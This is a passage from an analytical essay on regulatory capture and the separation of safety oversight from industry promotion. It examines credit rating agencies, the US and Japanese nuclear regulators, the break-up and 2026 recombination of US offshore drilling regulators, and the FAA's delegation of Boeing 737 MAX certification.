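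The board's judgement was useful even though its information was poor. Duflo and colleagues estimate that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Honest audits could supply some of the information the board lacked, which suggests dividing the work so that a random rule selects the auditor and the board's officials decide where to follow up.

### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade debt by how likely the borrower is to repay it. They are separate from the banks and other issuers whose debt they grade, but the issuers usually choose and pay them, much as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Before the 2008 crisis, banks packaged loans into securities and sought top grades for them. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if a rater objected, the bank could take the package to a more compliant rater. Scholl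 expects the same from auditors whom AI companies would choose and pay.

The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* more cautiously lists this "ratings shopping" as one of several possible causes of inflated grades. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support the idea that the agencies' business interests affected their judgement. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the grades that an agency paid by issuers and an agency paid by investors gave to the same companies. The grades differed more when the agency paid by issuers appeared to have more business at stake. Neither study is an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but each compares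 judgements of the same debt or companies.

Duflo and colleagues think recent American experience shows that market concentration alone does not keep reports reliable. They agree that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, and they found some evidence that even in Gujarat auditors with a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees. The three largest rating agencies take 91 per cent of their industry's revenue, but an agency could still lose an issuer's business immediately, while the losses from a bad grade might take years to appear and would fall mostly on investors.

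In 2010, during the debate over the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law, Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker tried to stop issuers from choosing their own credit rating agencies. Under their plan, an independent board would have assigned an agency for each initial rating of structured finance products, which are securities made from pooled loans and similar assets. The Senate passed a version of the plan in May, but Congress enacted a weaker provision. It required the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the problem, then stop issuers from choosing their raters to the extent that it judged a rule necessary or appropriate. The SEC was to use the Senate's system unless it found a better alternative.

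The American Securitization Forum, an industry group, complained that the plan would "eliminate independent judgment of the rating agencies". CEPR (2013), a Washington think tank, replied that the government already decides which agencies' ratings are acceptable. The assigned agency would also still make its own assessment, so choosing the rater would not determine the grade.

Scholl raises the more serious difficulty that random assignment removes the reward for doing better work than a competitor. The Gujarat experiment dealt with this by paying auditors more for accuracy, which the researchers could check by repeating a pollution reading within days. The accuracy of a credit rating may become clear only after years of repayments or defaults. An assignment board could fairly easily remove the pressure to please issuers, but rewarding good ratings would be harder.

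The SEC's staff completed the study, *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings*, in December 2012. According to a notice on its title page, the commission itself had expressed no view on the findings. The law firm Orrick's summary says the staff examined three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC programme, and other ways of paying rating agencies that would encourage accuracy. The staff did not choose among the options and recommended a roundtable.

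At the roundtable in May 2013, Franken and Wicker blamed shoddy ratings on payment by issuers and urged the SEC to move quickly (Carrier Management, 2013). In July they wrote to the head of the SEC, Mary Jo White, to press for action again. Their letter said the "status quo system" was still in place three years after Congress had passed the law (quoted in Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Sens. Wicker, Franken Push SEC to Implement Credit Ratings Industry Reform*).

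## Nuclear power and offshore drilling: splitting the regulator from the promoter

Gujarat's auditors and the credit rating agencies are private firms that depend on the businesses they judge. A government can create a similar conflict by asking one agency both to promote an industry and to keep it safe. An agency that wants more reactors or oil wells has a reason to approve one that may be unsafe, even if no company offers it anything. Governments have often responded by splitting such agencies, usually after a scandal or a disaster. Showing that a split worked requires evidence of a decision that the old agency would probably have made differently, not just a new organisation chart.

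### The US Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the new industry and to license its reactors. By the early 1970s critics were attacking this double role. At long public hearings on emergency cooling systems, some of the government's own reactor researchers said they doubted that the systems would work as well as the commission assumed. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened on 19 January 1975. Reactor development and nuclear weapons went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

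The old commission's regulatory staff moved to the NRC and kept applying the 1954 law. Since the early 1990s, reactor owners and other licence holders have paid most of the NRC's budget through fees. This financial tie is weaker than the one between Gujarat's plants and their auditors, because Congress sets the budget and a reactor owner cannot choose a more lenient regulator.

Accusations of capture continued after the split. In 1987 a House subcommittee published a report titled *NRC Coziness with Industry*. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel's lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and they drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. After the shutdown, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the lid, leaving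 only a thin inner lining to hold in the reactor's pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had made its decision largely to limit the owner's financial losses, though the NRC's chairman disputed this.

By then the NRC had operated for more than 25 years without a duty to promote nuclear power. If the inspector general was right, its officials still gave great weight to the owner's losses when the danger was uncertain. An industry still objects to costly orders even when its regulator has no duty to promote it.

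Other critics make the opposite charge, that the NRC's caution has almost stopped reactor construction. In an executive order in May 2025, President Trump said that the government had authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, but only two since then that had entered commercial operation. But the first period includes the NRC's early years, and utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, when electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs had risen sharply. Regulation contributed to those costs, so it may partly explain the decline, but the reactor counts don't measure how much.

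Congress and the president have since brought the NRC's mission closer to promotion. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to revise its mission statement to say that licensing would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The new statement, adopted in January 2025, describes the NRC's work as "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. Congress had done the opposite with the aviation regulator in 1996, when it removed the promotion of air travel from the agency's mandate. In an executive order of May 2025, the president told the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The same day he told the Department of Energy to approve a group of test reactors under its own authority, which gave the department that develops reactors the job of judging some of them.

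The NRC's independence from the White House has also weakened. An order in February 2025 required independent agencies to submit their significant regulations for White House review, and in June the president dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

None of this is industry capture if the public interest comes from the statutes, as Carpenter suggests. Congress may decide that the public needs more reactors, and an efficient regulator can still be strict. The dismissal still matters, because a commissioner who can be fired for displeasing the president has less protection if the president wants a particular reactor approved.

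### Japan's safety agency inside the industry ministry

Japan kept the promotion of nuclear power and the regulation of its safety in one ministry until 2012. In 2001 it created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency within that ministry, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The agency's officials were ministry staff and could expect to move to its other divisions. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a body outside the ministry, was supposed to check the agency's work.

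In March 2011 a tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission to investigate, led by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical scientist. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people. In July 2012 it called the accident man-made and concluded that the regulators had become captives of the electricity companies.

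The commission based this conclusion on particular decisions. By 2006 both the safety agency and the plant's owner, TEPCO, knew that a tsunami as high as the plant's grounds could cut off all the plant's power, but the agency did not make TEPCO fix the problem. The agency also knew that the United States had ordered precautions against a loss of power and cooling after the attacks of September 2001, but it did not require them in Japan. The electricity companies lobbied against stricter rules, partly because they feared that new requirements would help people suing to close existing plants.

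This is much stronger evidence of capture than the letter about railroads that Carpenter and Moss rejected. The commission's investigation established what the companies wanted, what they did to get it and which precautions the regulators then failed to require. It is harder to say how much of the failure came from the agency's place in the industry ministry. The Nuclear Safety Commission was outside that ministry, yet when it considered in the early 1990s whether plants should prepare for long power cuts, it asked electricity companies to help write the explanation of why plants didn't need to.

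Kurokawa's commission also found that the regulators lacked expertise and that TEPCO took advantage of knowing more than they did. Moving the regulators to another ministry would not close this knowledge gap. The commission warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not solve the problem.

### Japan's new regulator

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced both old bodies on 19 September 2012. It is part of the environment ministry, but its five commissioners decide independently of the minister. The prime minister appoints them with parliament's consent. The law that created the NRA also restricts its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Under the old system, officials who angered the industry ministry might later have had to work there, and the restriction was meant to remove that worry.

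The law allowed exceptions to this rule for the first five years, and most of the NRA's first employees came from the safety agency it replaced. Japan had few other people who knew how to inspect a reactor. The new regulator had different commissioners, stronger legal powers and a different parent ministry, but many of the same staff. It also still relied on electricity companies for much of the information about their plants.

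The NRA's decisions nevertheless look very different from its predecessor's. It introduced stricter safety standards in July 2013 and required every existing reactor to meet them before it could restart. Japan had no working reactor between September 2013 and August 2015. When several companies said in 2019 that they would finish required antiterrorism facilities late, the NRA refused to extend the deadline, and a reactor at the Sendai plant had to shut down in March 2020. The NRA also barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant from 2021 until the end of 2023 because of serious security failures. Its review of one reactor at the Tomari plant took twelve years.

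Some of this would probably have happened under any regulator. After Fukushima, much of the public opposed restarting reactors, and a safety agency still inside the industry ministry would also have had to be stricter. The later decisions are better evidence because by 2022 the government wanted to restart reactors faster and run them longer. In November 2024 the NRA still refused to let the Tsuruga plant's second reactor restart, its first formal refusal under the new standards.

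The NRA refused because it could not rule out an active geological fault under the reactor building. It did not have to prove that the fault was active, so the uncertainty counted against the company. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the American regulator had let the plant keep running while the danger was uncertain. The Tsuruga review also showed how much a regulator can depend on information from the company it regulates. The plant's owner had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in the documents it submitted, and the NRA suspended the review while it investigated. A regulator that accepted the rewritten descriptions without checking them might have reached a different conclusion, even without a secret agreement with the company.

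### Who decides how long a reactor may run

After Fukushima, Japan's nuclear safety law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years if the NRA approved. In 2022 the government decided to look for ways to run existing reactors longer, which meant changing the law that the NRA administered.

Between July and September 2022, NRA staff met industry ministry officials several times to discuss the change, before the commissioners took it up publicly. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a group critical of nuclear power, first disclosed the meetings in December. The NRA acknowledged them but denied that they had compromised its independence. It then tightened its rules on recording and disclosing contacts with the ministry.

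Regulators and ministries sometimes need to talk, particularly when changing laws that affect both. The objection to these meetings was that NRA staff were helping to prepare a change the ministry wanted before their own commissioners had publicly considered it. The no-return rule could not prevent this, because it only governs where officials work next.

In May 2023 parliament moved the time limit from the nuclear safety law to the electricity law, which the industry ministry administers. The basic limit is still 60 years, but a company can now exclude some of the time its reactor spent shut down, including for safety reviews. For example, a reactor with ten excludable years could run until 70 years after it first started. The NRA must still approve a plan for managing the ageing of any reactor that runs beyond 30 years, and again at least every ten years after that.

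The NRA's commissioners approved the new system by four votes to one in February 2023. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that neither new scientific knowledge nor a need for greater safety had prompted the change. The majority held that how long a country uses its reactors is a question of energy policy, and that the NRA's task is to decide whether each reactor is safe enough to run. This division of work is defensible and resembles placement by function. But a fixed limit also protected the regulator, because it closed old reactors automatically. The NRA now has to find a safety reason to close a reactor and defend its finding against the owner.

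The evidence from Japan is therefore mixed. The NRA has refused and delayed reactors when the government and the companies wanted them to run, so the split seems to have affected its decisions. But the split did not stop the industry ministry from regaining control of an important rule, partly with help from the regulator's own staff.

### The Minerals Management Service

The American split in offshore oil regulation was less complete, because all the resulting bodies stayed in the Interior Department. The department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982, after another of its agencies, the Geological Survey, had failed to collect oil and gas revenue properly. By 2010 the service employed about 1,600 people. It leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and inspected the companies' rigs.

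On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil. Within a month Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, had ordered the Minerals Management Service to be split up. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), he argued that its "three distinct and conflicting missions" kept it from doing its work properly. The department moved revenue collection to a separate office in 2010. In October 2011 it divided the remaining work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which issues drilling permits and inspects rigs.

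Many people thought the old service was an obvious case of capture. Soon after the explosion, Time's *The Minerals Management Service* said there was "no doubt" about it, and quoted the manager of the service's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, on why his employees had accepted gifts from oil companies: "They skeet shoot together." The employees were the locally raised inspectors in Kwak's example.

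The political scientist Christopher Carrigan doubts that the combination of missions explains the disaster. In *Reform in Real Time*, he traces the best-known scandal to a group of about 50 employees who handled payments that companies made in oil and gas instead of cash. Nine of the 19 workers accused had received gifts from the industry, and two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. The group belonged to the revenue division in Colorado, while most of the regulatory staff worked near the Gulf. The service had therefore already separated the two jobs to a considerable extent, and the worst misconduct did not involve the rig inspectors.

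The gifts in Lake Charles weaken this defence because they went to rig inspectors. They do not show that favours led anyone to overlook a fault on Deepwater Horizon, and Time conceded that it was too early to know whether lax regulation had caused the disaster. But they also suggest that the split did little to address inspectors' personal ties to the industry, such as growing up in the same places as its workers or going shooting with them, since moving the leasing staff to another bureau leaves those ties in place.

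Carrigan puts more weight on what Congress, presidents and the public wanted from the service. A 1995 law waived the government's royalties on many new deep-water leases, although the technology to drill safely at such depths was not yet available. Service officials testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009, which was mainly about drilling on land. Revenue continued to get attention, with 20 hearings in the later period.

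If Carrigan is right, a separate safety bureau would face much the same pressure from the same politicians. The largest oil spill in the country's history did not change public opinion for long. In a Gallup poll in March 2010, before the spill, people who put economic growth ahead of the environment outnumbered those with the opposite priority by 15 percentage points. A year later, their lead was 18 points.

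The commission that investigated the disaster concluded in 2011 that the agency's structure did matter. Combining leasing and safety in one office had created "internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and made the agency more susceptible to outside pressure, according to the article *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026). This fits with Carrigan's account, since politicians may have applied most of the pressure while the combination of jobs made it easier for the agency to give way.

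### What the offshore split changed

The new bureaus had to work together closely. An oil company sends its plan for exploring an area to the leasing bureau, then applies to the safety bureau for permission to drill each well in the plan. *Oil and Gas Management* (2012), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes the written agreements and procedures the two bureaus needed to coordinate. Both had their Gulf regional offices in New Orleans, and both answered to the interior secretary. Carrigan concludes that the formal division made little difference to how the staff dealt with one another.

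Oversight became stricter after the spill. From August 2010 the Interior Department required an environmental assessment of every plan for deep-water exploration or production, where it had previously exempted many plans from detailed review. New safety requirements also made some permits take longer to approve, at least at first. But separating leasing from safety cannot have caused the environmental requirement, because the department introduced it more than a year earlier, when a single agency under the same political pressure still handled both.

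GAO said it had not assessed whether the reorganisation improved oversight, because the department had only just completed it. But it found that the department's inspection records lacked correction dates for about half of the violations issued between January 2000 and September 2011. Without these dates, officials could not tell promptly whether companies had fixed dangerous equipment.

Four years later, GAO found that the safety bureau was still using investigation policies from before the disaster, which did not require investigators to plan their work, document their evidence or check its quality. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) adds that the bureau had no criteria for choosing between warnings, fines and its other penalties, so its inspectors treated similar violations inconsistently. The bureau had hired a consultant to assess its oversight in 2012 and to develop enforcement tools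 in 2013, but GAO found that it had not acted on the assessment or adopted the tools.

The bureau had also undone a smaller internal separation. After the spill, investigators suspected that the old service had favoured oil development over the environment. The safety bureau responded in 2011 by having its regional environmental staff report directly to a division chief at headquarters, so that regional managers could not push environmental concerns aside. In February 2015 it put these employees back under the regional directors, though the bureau's own name and place in the department stayed the same. GAO reviewed the bureau's planning documents and could find no clear reason for the change.

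The bureau later addressed these problems by issuing new policies and procedures in 2017 and 2018 and then analyzing the risks of the regional reporting structure. GAO has closed all of the recommendations listed with its 2016 report as implemented. Even before these changes, Frank Rusco, the GAO official responsible for the work, credited the bureau with much progress since its creation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*. He thought the regional employees deserved more of the credit than the leaders, who since 2013 had started several projects to improve the bureau's management and completed none of them successfully.

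Enforcement remained weak in at least one important area, the retirement of old wells and platforms. Oil companies must plug wells and remove platforms they no longer need, because abandoned equipment corrodes and can leak or collapse. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* found that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue for this work in June 2023, over three quarters of the equipment that companies should have been retiring. The safety bureau issued citations and orders that were little more than warnings, and it rarely imposed fines, which could take years to impose.

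The leasing bureau held about $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds from companies to cover clean-up costs of $40 billion to $70 billion, so taxpayers could have to pay if companies failed. Both bureaus were leaving the public exposed to costs that the industry was supposed to bear. This is consistent with capture, but GAO also points to unclear deadlines, slow procedures and rules that the bureaus had spent years trying to revise.

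The GAO reports show that an enforcement bureau can be separate from the leasing bureau for more than a decade and still fail to enforce important rules. They contain no clear example of the safety bureau stopping or punishing a company because it no longer had to consider leasing. This evidence doesn't show how a merged agency would have performed over the same period, and the old service might have done worse.

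### Leasing and safety together again

In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would recombine the two bureaus, and on 10 July the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, signed the order. The department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* makes the new agency responsible for leasing, inspections, safety and environmental enforcement. The revenue office stays separate and reports to a different assistant secretary.

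The department thus accepted only part of the argument for the 2010 split. It kept revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest, but described any conflict between leasing and safety as merely "perceived". It said that reviews of Deepwater Horizon had blamed the disaster mainly on failures by companies, not on how the old service was organised. Companies did run the rig and make the decisions that led directly to the explosion, but a better regulator might have stopped them. The 2011 commission thought that combining leasing and safety had made the regulator less effective.

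The department's other argument is that two bureaus duplicated managers, computer systems and support staff, and had to spend time coordinating. The industry agreed. Erik Milito, head of the National Ocean Industries Association, told Rigzone that two overlapping agencies applying the same law could cause inconsistency and delay (*DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM*). This is plausible, since almost every well needs decisions from both bureaus.

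Carrigan's work only partly supports the merger, however. The Regulatory Review gives the most detail on a coordination problem between the old service's regulatory offices, which had information on oil companies' production, and its revenue offices, which needed that information to collect the right amount. The merger may reduce friction between leasing and safety, but it leaves regulation and revenue in separate bodies, so it doesn't address the coordination failure for which Carrigan had the best evidence.

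Members of Congress who oppose the merger fear that it removes a "firewall" between developing offshore resources and overseeing safety. Senior Democrats asked the GAO to investigate days before Burgum signed the order, according to Rep. Jared Huffman's office. The lead investigator of the 2011 commission called the plan "exceedingly reckless", but Walter Cruickshank, a longtime offshore regulator, said a well-designed agency could still focus on safety.

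Staffing may matter as much as structure. Northey and Stevenson (2026) reported in April, in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, that both bureaus had already lost scores of employees. The administration has proposed cutting their combined staff by a further 20 per cent, while the new agency will also oversee the country's first offshore mining industry. Burgum says he wants more inspectors and intends to save on support staff. If he hires them, the merged agency might visit rigs more often than the two separate bureaus did, but if the cuts reach the inspectors, safety could suffer regardless of how the agency is structured.

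The new agency has since proposed changes to a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic. According to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*, the changes would affect requirements for relief rigs, equipment to contain spills and the monitoring of blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. The department says the changes would give companies more flexibility while keeping drilling safe. The proposal carries out an earlier executive order on developing Alaska's resources, and a separate safety bureau under the same secretary could have received the same instruction. The merger therefore may not explain the proposal, although opponents may see it as the merger's first result.

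### Why an imperfect split may still be better

Separate agencies may still be preferable despite all these failures, because they should be compared with a merged agency under similar pressure, not with a perfectly independent one. According to The Regulatory Review, Carrigan himself found that American federal agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse on average than those that do not. He suggests that this may be because they have to balance conflicting goals while also coordinating their tasks, so the pattern does not prove capture. It also does not show that splitting an existing agency would improve its performance, because governments may give combined missions to agencies whose work is harder to begin with.

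Separation can also make meetings and disagreements more visible. In Japan's old system, a safety official who met colleagues from elsewhere in the industry ministry was holding an internal meeting. Once the NRA was separate, it had to explain similar meetings, and it tightened its disclosure rules in response. Ishiwatari's vote against the new lifetime system was also public. Within a single ministry, an official with the same objection might have lost the argument in a meeting that nobody outside heard about.

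Even a partial split gives safety officials their own leaders and budget, and a director who is responsible only for safety has no leasing target to meet. The interior secretary can still overrule that director, but the disagreement has to reach the secretary first. In a merged agency, one director can settle a conflict between safety and leasing before it reaches anyone else. The split protects the public only if someone outside the department can see the disagreement and wants to act on it.

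A weak split can persuade people that the government has solved a problem when it has not. Carrigan regards the breakup of the Minerals Management Service as largely symbolic, and notes that symbolic reforms can mislead the public in this way. He also thinks they can be useful, because after a disaster voters may briefly demand changes that they would not support a few years later. A reorganisation with little practical effect satisfies that demand without committing the government to a policy that voters will soon reject. This is a benefit only if the public's earlier, more relaxed view of the risk was right. If people learned something true about offshore drilling from the disaster, a symbolic response wasted the best opportunity to act on it.

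The case for keeping an imperfect split is strongest where the regulator has powers that the promoter cannot easily take back, such as the NRA's power to refuse a restart. It is weaker where one minister controls both bodies and can reunite them by signing an order. The Marine Minerals Administration will provide some evidence on whether the offshore split was worthwhile. Burgum's order gives the agency's director nine months to set clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, and a year to report on what the agency has done to expand and modernise its inspections.

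## Aircraft certification: oversight handed back to the manufacturer

The United States never split the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as it split its nuclear and offshore regulators. Instead, in 1996, it amended the law that describes the agency's purpose. The FAA is separate from aircraft manufacturers, but it lets their employees do much of the checking on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that the agency had approved the aircraft without understanding one of its important systems.

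### What Congress changed in 1996

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the FAA both to regulate and to promote air commerce. In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* reports that critics said the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety, and that the transportation secretary asked Congress to re-examine the agency's two roles.

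That October the U.S. Congress passed a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate". It made four changes to the wording of the law:

- It put a new item at the top of the FAA's list of considerations, making safety and security "the highest priorities in air commerce".
- It struck the words "its development and" from an instruction to regulate air commerce in the way that best promotes its development and safety.
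- It cut "promoting" from the phrase "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics", and added a mention of new aviation technology.
- In a separate section on what the FAA must encourage, it inserted "safety of" before "air commerce".

The FAA therefore kept a duty to encourage and develop civil aviation. The House had wanted to strike the promotional language from the separate section as well, but the final law followed the Senate's version, which added safety and left development in place. In their report on the compromise, negotiators from both chambers wrote that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. They wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict between promotion and safety.

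Carrigan called the breakup of the offshore regulator largely symbolic, and the legislators came close to saying the same about their own reform. Even a complete ban on promotion would have left the FAA relying on manufacturers' employees to check their own company's designs.

### How a company's employees certify its aircraft

Before an airliner can carry passengers, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer's engineers run the tests and calculations, since they designed the aircraft and hold the data. Someone then has to decide whether each set of results meets the relevant requirement, and a new airliner involves far more of these decisions than the FAA's staff can make. World of Aviation, reporting on a government audit in 2021, said the FAA's Boeing oversight office had 47 staff. Boeing had about 1,500 employees with authority to act for the FAA.

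Congress has allowed the FAA to delegate this work for more than half a century. For a long time the agency mainly appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers, who reported to FAA staff. In 2005 it created a system called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises a whole company, and Boeing joined in 2009. At the time of the 737 MAX, the process ran roughly as follows:

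1. The FAA approved the company's procedures and listed the functions it could perform.
2. The company chose employees to perform them, known at Boeing as authorised representatives. Boeing paid them and Boeing managers supervised them, but in judging whether a design complied they had to represent the FAA's interests.
3. For each new aircraft, the company proposed how it would show compliance. The FAA decided which findings to make itself and which to leave to the representatives.
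4. The company's engineers produced the evidence, and either a representative or an FAA engineer decided whether it was good enough.
5. The FAA issued the type certificate. It also audited the company's certification unit and could suspend or withdraw its authority.

The FAA let the manufacturer do most of the certification work, but it kept the final decision and could take back any part. To decide which parts to take back, it had to know which were dangerous, and it learned this mainly from the manufacturer.

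### The 737 MAX's flight-control software

The 737 MAX updated an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing fitted larger engines, which made the aircraft less stable in certain flight conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air.

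On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 false readings also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board both aircraft.

Much of what is known about Boeing's dealings with the FAA comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. It describes several pieces of information that authorised representatives had but, as far as the committee could establish, did not pass on.

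In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the condition as "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of the result.

In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. They wrote in their minutes that emphasising MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

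In December 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Both problems contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not deal with them properly, and the FAA did not hear about them from the representative.

In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the aircraft's stabiliser further at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

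In July 2019, the New York Times reported that two relatively inexperienced FAA engineers oversaw Boeing's early work on MCAS, and that the agency eventually handed approval of the system to Boeing. Boeing had described MCAS as a small addition to a familiar system, the kind of work a regulator with few staff should delegate, so the decision looked more reasonable than it was. The House committee notes that Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have drawn more scrutiny. Boeing's account of its own product thus helped determine how closely the FAA examined it.

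Much of this was within the rules. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS and did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of it until after the first crash. The House committee also says that not every failure by a representative broke FAA rules, and that Boeing had no obligation to disclose the ten-second simulator result. Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would therefore not have given the FAA all of this information.

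Critics also blame the decision to certify the MAX as a change to an existing aircraft. A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported that all the experts it asked said certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would not have led to closer scrutiny or made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate exempted the aircraft from many safety rules introduced since 1967. The House committee thought that a new certificate might have exposed the risks of MCAS. But a new certificate would also have required more findings, and the FAA would probably have delegated many of them to the same representatives.

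### Pressure on the people who certify

In 2016, at the height of the MAX certification work, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. They show that many representatives felt a conflict between their two roles, but not how often pressure changed a finding.

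Representatives could come under pressure without a bribe or a threat, because withholding an approval could delay a programme that their colleagues and managers were trying to finish on time. Senior managers on the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In the bribery models, the agent has to offer the supervisor something in exchange for silence. Boeing did not need to, because it already controlled its representatives' pay and careers.

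The FAA took action over some of this pressure. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a $1.21 million settlement of two cases. In one, the FAA alleged that Boeing had set up its certification programme improperly and pressured or interfered with its members. The other involved similar pressure over an aircraft inspection. The inspector general found that Boeing's certification unit still did not ensure its members were independent enough. In a later whistleblower report, the Senate Commerce Committee said that the FAA's Boeing office was investigating continued undue pressure, and that Boeing had ignored warnings from its specialist engineers on the 737 MAX and the 787.

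In a draft survey from February 2020 of staff in the FAA's aviation safety organisation, 49 per cent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43 per cent thought it delegated too much certification work to industry. Thirty-four per cent said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues did not report safety issues. Many thought senior leaders cared too much about the industry's business goals.

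The House committee called the result regulatory capture. The 787 is stronger evidence for this than MCAS. With MCAS, the FAA mostly failed to act on things it did not know, and a shortage of staff could have had the same effect. With the 787, the FAA had the expertise to see a problem with lightning protection, but its managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing. One example does not establish the consistent or repeated pattern that Carpenter and Moss require, but several FAA officials described similar cases to the committee.

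The criticism came from both parties. Roger Wicker, the Republican senator who had pressed for reform of credit ratings, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee when its staff also investigated the FAA. They found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran these tests itself after the crashes, under intense public scrutiny, while it was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. Taking work back from Boeing therefore did not remove Boeing's influence over that work.

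### The case for delegation

In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency estimated it would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to end delegation altogether and do all the work itself. Taking back only the riskiest decisions would cost much less, provided the FAA could identify them.

Supporters also cite the safety record, which the inspector general calls historically excellent, but it is weak evidence for delegation. American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and Boeing held its ODA authority for most of that period. That record also reflects pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, and it leaves out both MAX crashes because the airlines were foreign, even though the FAA had certified the aircraft.

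Manufacturers have their own reasons to find defects, since a crash can ground a whole fleet and lose them orders. In May 2017, just before the first MAX delivery, Boeing temporarily stopped flying all 21 MAX aircraft it had built because a supplier might have provided faulty engine parts.

The strongest argument for having checkers inside the company is that they notice things outsiders may miss. An authorised representative questioned the reliance on one sensor almost three years before the Lion Air crash, and an FAA engineer working from Boeing's documents might not have seen the problem. But this helps the regulator only if representatives report what they notice, and those whose careers depend on Boeing have reasons not to report it.

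More outside review might not have solved this problem either. In 2013 the FAA grounded the 787 after batteries caught fire on two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire. The FAA had reviewed the assessment and did not catch the omission.

### The 2020 reforms and the door plug

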